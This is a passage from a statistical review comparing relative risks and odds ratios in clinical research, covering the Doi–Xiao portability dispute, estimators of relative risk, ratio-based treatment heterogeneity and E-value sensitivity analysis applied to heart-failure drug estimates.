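Doi and colleagues also analysed 140,620 trials from 14,960 Cochrane meta-analyses. Odds ratios showed no association with how common the outcome was, while relative risks moved towards 1 as the outcome became more common. They concluded that trials should report odds ratios, and that doctors should convert these into absolute risks.

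The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that real treatments have constant odds ratios. One can just as easily start from a drug with a constant relative risk of 0.5, whose odds ratio is 0.49 at a baseline risk of 2% and 0.17 at 80%. By the same reasoning, the odds ratio would be the measure that depends on baseline risk. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call Doi's argument circular for this reason.

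Targeted-BEHRT's simulations have the same property because their logistic formula fixes the odds ratio. In the earlier illustration of that formula, the odds ratio was 1.65 in both sexes, but the relative risk was 1.32 in men and 1.18 in women. That difference comes from the formula and isn't evidence about any drug.

Settling the question requires data, and Doi's analysis also has a weakness here because it pooled trials of thousands of unrelated treatments. If the odds ratio rises with baseline risk for some treatments and falls for others, the pooled trials can show no association. In their 2020 reply, Xiao and colleagues separately analyzed each of 40,243 Cochrane meta-analyses, in which the trials address the same question. In nearly half, the rank correlation between the odds ratio and baseline risk was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and most correlations were negative.

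This evidence is also weaker than it looks. The meta-analyses could include as few as three trials, and a correlation that strong arises by chance a third of the time with three trials and 42% of the time with four. The correlation is also negative partly because of a statistical artifact. If few patients in a trial's control group happen to die, the trial will appear to have a low baseline risk and a high odds ratio. This creates a negative correlation even when the true odds ratio is constant, and it affects relative risks in the same way.

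Doi's group responded in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022). The group accepted that people may misread an odds ratio as a relative risk but called this trivial compared with relative risk's dependence on baseline risk. It also argued that a difference in the odds ratio between a population and its subgroups is expected and isn't a bias. By then, Xiao and colleagues had examined 20,198 meta-analyses and found that the stability of both ratios varied between settings. They cite meta-analyses in which the relative risk was stable and the odds ratio wasn't.

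*Likelihood ratio interpretation of the relative risk* (2023) calls it naive to treat relative risk as an effect measure. It proposes dividing the relative risk of having the event by the relative risk of not having it, which gives the odds ratio. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining trials, describes relative risk as a reasonable way to avoid the odds ratio's lack of collapsibility. But it repeats Doi's point that because relative risk is bounded, the same value cannot hold across widely varying baseline risks.

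*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* explains that a relative risk can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline risk, so at a baseline of 40% the maximum is 2.5. This limit matters only when a treatment increases risk, since a relative risk below 1, such as 0.75, is possible at any baseline. For treatments that prevent events, whether the relative risk is constant across patients depends on biology.

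Xiao and colleagues have the stronger case, because neither ratio is stable for every treatment. They advise reporting how a treatment's effect varies with baseline risk, whichever measure is used. The choice between the two ratios matters little when the outcome is rare, because they are then almost equal.

It matters more when baseline risks vary widely. Doi and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of hormone treatment for prostate cancer in which mortality ranged from 2% to 59% across the trials. The combined relative risk was 0.75 and the combined odds ratio was 0.64. For a patient with a 10% risk of death, the first implies treating 40 people to prevent one death and the second implies treating 30. (Doi and colleagues print 80 and 58 for this patient, but those figures fit a risk of 5%.)

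### From a relative risk to a patient's benefit

Under the Cochrane method, a doctor estimates the patient's risk without treatment over a certain period and applies the relative risk to it:

Absolute benefit = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

The meta-analysis of intensive blood pressure treatment in diabetes gave a relative risk of 0.80 (0.73–0.89) for cardiovascular events. For a patient with a 10% risk, intensive treatment would lower it to 8%, a benefit of two percentage points, so doctors would have to treat 50 such patients to prevent one event. Across the confidence interval, the benefit ranges from 1.1 to 2.7 points, or one event prevented for every 91 to 37 patients treated.

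This interval covers only the uncertainty in the relative risk. If the doctor estimates a patient's baseline risk at 10% when it is really 5%, the calculated absolute benefit will be twice the true one. The baseline must also be the risk without the treatment, over about the same length of time as the trials. A risk model built from patients who were mostly taking the drug already will underestimate the untreated risk. A relative risk from a four-week trial may not apply to a ten-year risk.

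Doctors can also mistakenly put an odds ratio into the formula instead of a relative risk. Xiao and colleagues give the example of an odds ratio of 2 and a baseline risk of 20%. The risk with treatment is 33%, but this mistake would give 40%.

Applying one relative risk to every patient is most dangerous when the true relative risk changes with the patient's condition. In the earlier example, where the drug helped most people but harmed the frail, the overall relative risk was 0.93. Applying that figure to a frail patient with a 30% risk of death gives a predicted risk of 28%, but the drug actually raises the risk to 40%. The predicted absolute benefit is also largest for the frail, the only people the drug harms, because it is proportional to baseline risk.

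Side effects need a separate calculation, because they may not increase with the risk of the disease. Suppose the treatment in the diabetes example caused a serious side effect in 1% of patients, whatever their cardiovascular risk. At a relative risk of 0.80, the events prevented would outnumber the side effects only among patients with a baseline risk above 5%. Calculating that threshold requires the side-effect rate as well as the relative risk.

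### What reporting guidelines ask for

Boughdiri and colleagues cite the 2010 version of CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, as recommending both a relative and an absolute measure, because neither gives the full picture alone. The 2025 revision keeps this requirement for yes-or-no outcomes. It also recommends reporting the results in each group, from which a reader can work out the baseline risk in the trial.

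STROBE, the equivalent guideline for observational studies, is less demanding. Researchers only have to consider translating relative risks into absolute risks over a meaningful period, where relevant. A study based on health records can therefore follow STROBE and still report its main result only as a ratio.

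## Does relative risk make an estimate more robust to error?

Whether relative risk is the more robust measure depends on the error. Rao and colleagues remark that researchers have rarely evaluated causal methods for "robustness in RR". They seem to mean accuracy when the result is a relative risk, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that relative risk is itself more robust.

Suppose that 2.0% of patients would have a stroke without a drug and 1.5% with it. The table shows what three kinds of error do to the estimated effect:

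| | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Relative risk | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.75 | −0.5 points |
| Both risks multiplied by 1.5 | 3.0% | 2.25% | 0.75 | −0.75 points |
| One point added to both risks | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.83 | −0.5 points |
| Treated risk multiplied by 1.4 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.05 | +0.1 points |

Relative risk is unaffected by the first error because the factor of 1.5 cancels. A network might make this error if it learned from patients at higher risk than the ones in the study. Missed diagnoses can cancel in the same way. If GPs fail to code a quarter of strokes in both groups, both risks shrink by a quarter and the ratio stays the same. This is an advantage in primary-care data, but it disappears if one group sees the doctor more often and has fewer missed diagnoses.

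The second error arises when a code list includes events that aren't the disease, like the moles and fibroids on the list for the Oxford cancer study. If these are equally common in both groups, the risk difference is unaffected, but the relative risk moves towards 1.0. It moves further when the disease is rarer. Adding one percentage point to risks of 20% and 15% changes the relative risk from 0.75 to 0.76, while adding one to risks of 0.2% and 0.15% changes it from 0.75 to 0.96.

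The third error is confounding, and neither scale helps with it. The relative risk is above 1 exactly when the risk difference is above 0, so confounding that makes a helpful drug look harmful on one scale also does so on the other.

Confounding rarely cancels in the ratio, because it usually pushes the two risks in opposite directions. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients, it raised the treated group's risk from 12% to 16.8%, a factor of 1.4, and lowered the untreated group's from 15% to 9%, a factor of 0.6. The relative risk was therefore too high by a factor of 1.4/0.6, or 2.33.

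The Oxford simulations can't show whether one scale is more robust, because Rao and colleagues measured every method's error on relative risk alone.

### The average of ratios and the ratio of averages

Averaging patients' relative risks can also make a treatment look harmful when it lowers the average risk, a mistake that averaging risk differences avoids. Suppose a treatment raises one patient's risk from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 20% to 10%. Their relative risks are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and suggest harm. But the average risk falls from 10.5% to 6%, a relative risk of 0.57.

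The average of 1.25 leads to a contradiction. Inverting both ratios, to compare no treatment with treatment, gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25. By this method, treating these patients would raise their risk by a quarter, and so would leaving them untreated.

Risk differences don't have this problem. The two patients' differences, +1 and −10 percentage points, average to −4.5, which is also the change in the average risk. Relative risks average to the population's relative risk only when weighted by baseline risk, as described earlier: (1 × 2 + 20 × 0.5)/21 = 0.57. Boughdiri and colleagues point out that a model of individual relative risks therefore doesn't directly provide the population's relative risk.

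This mistake is easy to make with a network that has two outcome heads, because it predicts both risks for every patient. Averaging the patients' individual risk ratios would also give great influence to patients with tiny predicted risks. A patient whose predicted risk goes from 0.01% to 0.1% contributes a ratio of 10, although the difference is only 0.09 percentage points.

The formula printed in the Targeted-BEHRT paper is ambiguous on this point. Apart from small differences in notation, it is

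Relative risk = E[ E[H(X, 1)] / E[H(X, 0)] ]

where H is the predicted outcome and E is an average. If the two inner averages are over patients, the fraction is already the population's relative risk, and the outer average has nothing left to do within a single dataset. If H stands for one patient's predictions, the formula describes an average of individual ratios, which would be wrong.

The rest of the paper supports the first reading. Rao and colleagues calculated a relative risk in each of the five folds and took the mean, so the outer average is probably over folds. Each fold contained thousands of patients, so averaging the five ratios would give almost the same answer as pooling all patients. They used this formula only for methods without a correction step, such as TARNet and logistic regression, while the Targeted-BEHRT estimates came from CV-TMLE. *Evaluating bias in target trial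 emulation for heart failure* describes the calculation for its ordinary TMLE more clearly, as the ratio of the mean predicted risk with treatment to the mean predicted risk without it.

### Estimators of relative risk

Boughdiri and colleagues worked out how several estimators of relative risk behave. The weighting estimator divides one weighted total by another:

Relative risk = Σ [t × y / e(x)] / Σ [(1 − t) × y / (1 − e(x))]

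As before, t is the treatment, y the outcome and e(x) the propensity score. The outcome-model estimator is the ratio of the two average predicted risks.

They show that, surprisingly, weighting is more precise with an estimated propensity score than with the true one. Suppose a trial assigns each of 1,000 patients by coin toss, the drug does nothing, and 10% of patients die. By chance, 520 patients get the drug and 52 of them die, while 480 don't get it and 48 of them die. Weighting by the true probability of 0.5 gives a relative risk of 52/48, or 1.08. Weighting by the actual shares, 0.52 and 0.48, corrects for the uneven split and gives 1.0.

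There are two ways to build a doubly robust estimator. The simpler one corrects each average risk separately, as in the earlier section on TMLE, and then divides. The other, called the one-step estimator, starts from the uncorrected ratio and corrects that. If G₁ and G₀ are the average predicted risks and A₁ and A₀ are the corrected ones, it is

One-step relative risk = (G₁ / G₀) × (1 − A₀ / G₀) + A₁ / G₀

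The two approaches give the same estimator for a risk difference, but their estimates of relative risk can differ greatly. In the 2,000-patient example, dividing the corrected risks, 12% by 15%, gives the true relative risk of 0.80. The one-step formula, which starts from the uncorrected risks of 16.8% and 9.0%, gives 0.09, as if the drug prevented nine tenths of deaths.

The one-step estimator fails because it approximates the ratio with a straight line near the starting point. That works for small corrections, but here the untreated risk has to rise by two thirds. Boughdiri and colleagues show that this estimator needs either accurate propensity scores and a correct model of untreated risk, or two correct outcome models. They recommend dividing one corrected risk by the other, which needs weaker assumptions and is easier to compute.

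Rare events make any of these estimates imprecise. In a simple trial, the approximate variance of the estimated relative risk is

RR² × [ (1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₀) / (n₀p₀) ]

where p₁ and p₀ are the risks in the two groups and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients. Halving a small risk roughly doubles its term. With 10,000 patients in each group, an estimate that happened to equal the true effect would have these 95% intervals:

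| True risks | Relative risk | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) | −0.5 points (−0.86 to −0.14) |
| 0.2% and 0.15% | 0.75 (0.38 to 1.46) | −0.05 points (−0.17 to 0.07) |

The choice between relative risk and risk difference doesn't change how strong the evidence is. On both scales, the estimate is about 2.7 standard errors from no effect in the first row and about 0.8 in the second, where events are ten times rarer. When events become rarer, the interval for the relative risk widens and the one for the risk difference narrows. The narrower interval doesn't make the risk difference more reliable, because the difference itself shrinks even more.

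Boughdiri and colleagues compared the estimators' confidence intervals in simulated datasets of 1,000 patients. They left out weighting because extreme propensity scores made its intervals far too wide. When the baseline outcome was nonlinear but the propensity model was correct, only the doubly robust estimator built on ordinary regression had acceptable coverage. The versions built on random forests had poor coverage, and in a simulation with linear relationships they needed more than 10,000 patients to estimate the relative risk accurately. These simulations used continuous outcomes with positive averages, so they don't test how well the estimators work for rare events.

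Boughdiri and colleagues then applied the estimators to 8,270 patients with traumatic brain injury to see whether tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, affected deaths within 28 days. They adjusted for 17 confounders. The estimated relative risks differed in direction even though they came from the same patients. Most were above 1, suggesting harm, but weighting with a random forest suggested a benefit.

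### Relative risks that vary between patients

The estimators above give one relative risk for a whole population. Other methods estimate how the ratio changes with a patient's characteristics, and they can find variation that doesn't exist.

*Estimation and Validation of Ratio-based Conditional Average Treatment Effects Using Observational Data* (Yadlowsky, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single characteristic, z. The average number of events is z² with or without treatment, so the true ratio is 1 for everyone. Treated patients mostly have positive values of z, where z² rises, and untreated patients mostly have negative values, where it falls. Fitting a standard Poisson regression to each group therefore gives a rising curve for the treated and a falling one for the untreated. The ratio of the two curves is about exp(1.6z), which is 5.0 at z = 1 and 0.2 at z = −1.

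The error comes from fitting the wrong curve to each of two groups with different mixes of patients, even though the groups overlap and there is no hidden confounder. A randomised trial would avoid it, because both groups would have the same mix of patients and the two wrong curves would match.

Yadlowsky and colleagues propose modelling the ratio directly. They assume that its logarithm is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, and use flexible models for the propensity score and for the outcome without treatment. If the assumption about the ratio holds, only one of the two models has to be right. In simulations, this method ranked patients best when the ratio had the assumed form but the outcome without treatment followed a complicated pattern. When the ratio followed a complicated pattern, dividing the predictions of two boosted-tree models worked better.

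They developed the method for relapses in multiple sclerosis, comparing 1,050 German patients on teriflunomide with 1,741 on dimethyl fumarate. To check such a model, they rank a separate set of patients by predicted ratio, then estimate the actual ratio, with adjustment, in smaller and smaller top-ranked groups. If the ranking is perfect, the estimates should rise as the groups shrink. They prove that this holds for ratios of average outcomes and give an example in which it fails for odds ratios.

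Shirvaikar and colleagues adapted the causal forest, which normally splits patients into groups so that the risk difference varies as much as possible between them. For each possible split, their version fits a regression on the relative scale and tests whether the treatment effect differs between the two groups. It then uses the split with the strongest evidence of a difference.

In simulations where the effect varied, the new forest had more statistical power to detect the variation than the standard forest, by an average of 5.2% in simulated trials and 10.3% in simulated observational data. This is a reason to look for variation on the relative scale, but the observational simulations assumed that the analyst had data on every confounder.

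The results on real patients were less convincing. The LEADER trial tested the diabetes drug liraglutide, and Shirvaikar and colleagues looked for variation in its effect on five outcomes among 8,750 participants. The relative-risk forest found significant variation for one outcome, heart failure or death, with a p-value of 0.027. If the drug's relative effect were the same for everyone and the tests were independent, at least one of the five would produce a p-value that low about 13% of the time. The forest also predicted that liraglutide would harm 7.6% of patients, and a similar prediction for aspirin did not hold up.

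### How much confounding would explain an estimate?

Relative risk is most useful for dealing with error when an analyst wants to know how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce a result. This use dates from the 1950s dispute over smoking. Smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that if the gene were a single yes-or-no factor, it would have to be at least 10.73 times as common in smokers as in non-smokers to explain the whole difference.

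Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a more general limit, which needs two numbers. The first, a, is how many times more common the confounder is among treated patients than among untreated ones. The second, b, is how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. (For a confounder with several levels, each number is the largest ratio.) The bounding factor is

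B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

and the true relative risk can't be lower than the observed one divided by B. For a treatment that appears to prevent the outcome, the true relative risk can't be higher than the observed one multiplied by B, with a now comparing untreated patients to treated ones.

In the 2,000-patient example, severe illness is four times as common among the treated (80% against 20%) and multiplies the risk of death by five. B is therefore 4 × 5/8 = 2.5. Dividing the crude relative risk of 1.87 by 2.5 gives a lower bound of 0.75 for the true relative risk, which is 0.80. An analyst who had no data on severity but could guess the two ratios, four and five, would learn that confounding might explain all of the apparent harm.

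For smoking, Ding and VanderWeele's result is stronger than Cornfield's. Even a gene that was 10.73 times as common in smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73 would have a bounding factor of only 5.63, which would leave a relative risk of at least 1.91. To explain the whole association, both numbers would have to be about 21, or one would have to be higher if the other were lower.

Epidemiologists call this last figure the E-value. It is the smallest value that a and b could have, if they were equal, for confounding to explain an estimate completely:

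E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the relative risk is below 1, the analyst first replaces it with 1/RR. The stroke drug at the start of this section has a relative risk of 0.75, so its E-value is 2.0.

The limit is easy to use because it doesn't depend on the baseline risk or on how common the confounder is. Reporting an estimate as a ratio doesn't make it harder to explain away, though, since Ding and VanderWeele show that the same factor also limits the risk difference. A confounder with a and b both equal to 2 could account for the whole reduction in strokes from 2.0% to 1.5%, whether an analyst reports it as a relative risk of 0.75 or a difference of 0.5 percentage points. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* accordingly calculates the E-value for a risk difference by first dividing one adjusted risk by the other.

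The relative scale does have an advantage for describing the confounder. If a and b are risk differences instead of ratios, Ding and VanderWeele's conditions depend on how many categories the confounder has and weaken as that number grows. Ding and VanderWeele therefore suggest measuring the confounder's strength in ratios even when the treatment effect is expressed as a difference.

### The confounding behind the beta-blocker result

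The same mathematics shows how much confounding could have misled Targeted-BEHRT in the heart failure study. Beta-blockers had a ratio of 0.69 for death in trials, but the network estimated 1.16. The bias factor is 1.16/0.69, or 1.68. Many combinations of a and b could produce it:

| How many times more common the confounder is in patients starting the drug | Smallest factor by which it must multiply the risk of death |
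|---|---|
| 1.5 | impossible |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 |

These associations must remain after the network's adjustments. One mild symptom is unlikely to have associations that strong, but the confounder can be a combination of things, such as breathlessness, frailty and a poor ejection fraction. Some recorded signs of severity differed greatly between the groups. Among patients starting a beta-blocker, 28.2% were taking an aldosterone antagonist, which doctors often add when heart failure is more severe, compared with 14.3% of the controls. The network could adjust for that prescription, but the underlying severity may have differed in ways that the record didn't capture.

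The figure of 2.75 assumes that confounding explains the whole gap. If controls who started a beta-blocker later had already moved the ratio from 0.69 to 0.85, a and b would need to be only about 2.1 to explain the rest. The estimates are also uncertain, so the required values could be lower or higher. They would be about 1.6 to move the ratio from the top of the trials' interval (0.88) to the bottom of the network's (1.03), and about 4.2 to move it from the bottom of the trials' interval (0.54) to the top of the network's (1.28).

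### Criticisms of the E-value

The E-value is calculated from the estimate alone, so it doesn't measure how much confounding a study actually has. Targeted-BEHRT estimated a relative risk of 1.44 for digoxin and death, which gives an E-value of 2.24. Any study with the same estimate would have the same E-value, however carefully it was done. An analyst who didn't know the trial result might have doubted that a hidden factor could be strong enough to explain this estimate, and concluded that digoxin increases the risk of death.

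*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) reviewed 87 papers that reported a total of 516 E-values. Only 14 said that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. E-values in these 14 papers were similar in size to those in papers that expressed more confidence, so the size of the E-values doesn't seem to explain the difference in confidence.

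*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that, to reduce the risk of misuse, researchers give an E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate, name the confounders they are worried about, and compare the E-value with how strongly measured characteristics predict the outcome. For digoxin, the confidence limit nearest to 1.0 was 1.30, which has an E-value of 1.92.

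An E-value can also make an estimate look more fragile than it is, because it describes the worst case. The hypothetical neurological condition in Rao's paracetamol analysis had a = 3 (15% of one group against 5% of the other) and b = 4.5, so its bounding factor is 2.08. The actual bias from such a condition would be

(1 + 3.5 × 0.15) / (1 + 3.5 × 0.05) = 1.30

A confounder has much less effect when most patients in both groups don't have it. The E-value for Rao's estimate of 1.27 is only 1.86, but a condition this uncommon would have to be far stronger than that to explain the estimate. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) describes another way to calculate limits, which needs one fewer parameter and can give a narrower range.

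Applying the E-value formula to the wrong measure causes further errors. The weighting analysis of digoxin produced a hazard ratio of 2.30. If deaths were rare, the E-value would be 4.0. The tutorial recommends converting the hazard ratio when at least 15% of patients have the event, which lowers the E-value to 2.9.

Finally, the standard E-value measures only how strong confounding would have to be to move an estimate to no effect. For the network's beta-blocker estimate of 1.16, that is 1.59. But beta-blockers save lives, and moving the estimate to the trial result would take associations of about 2.75. An analyst who sees only the 1.59 might conclude that modest confounding could explain the apparent harm and that the drug probably does nothing. Ding and VanderWeele's formula can calculate the 2.75, but only for someone who already has a true value in mind.
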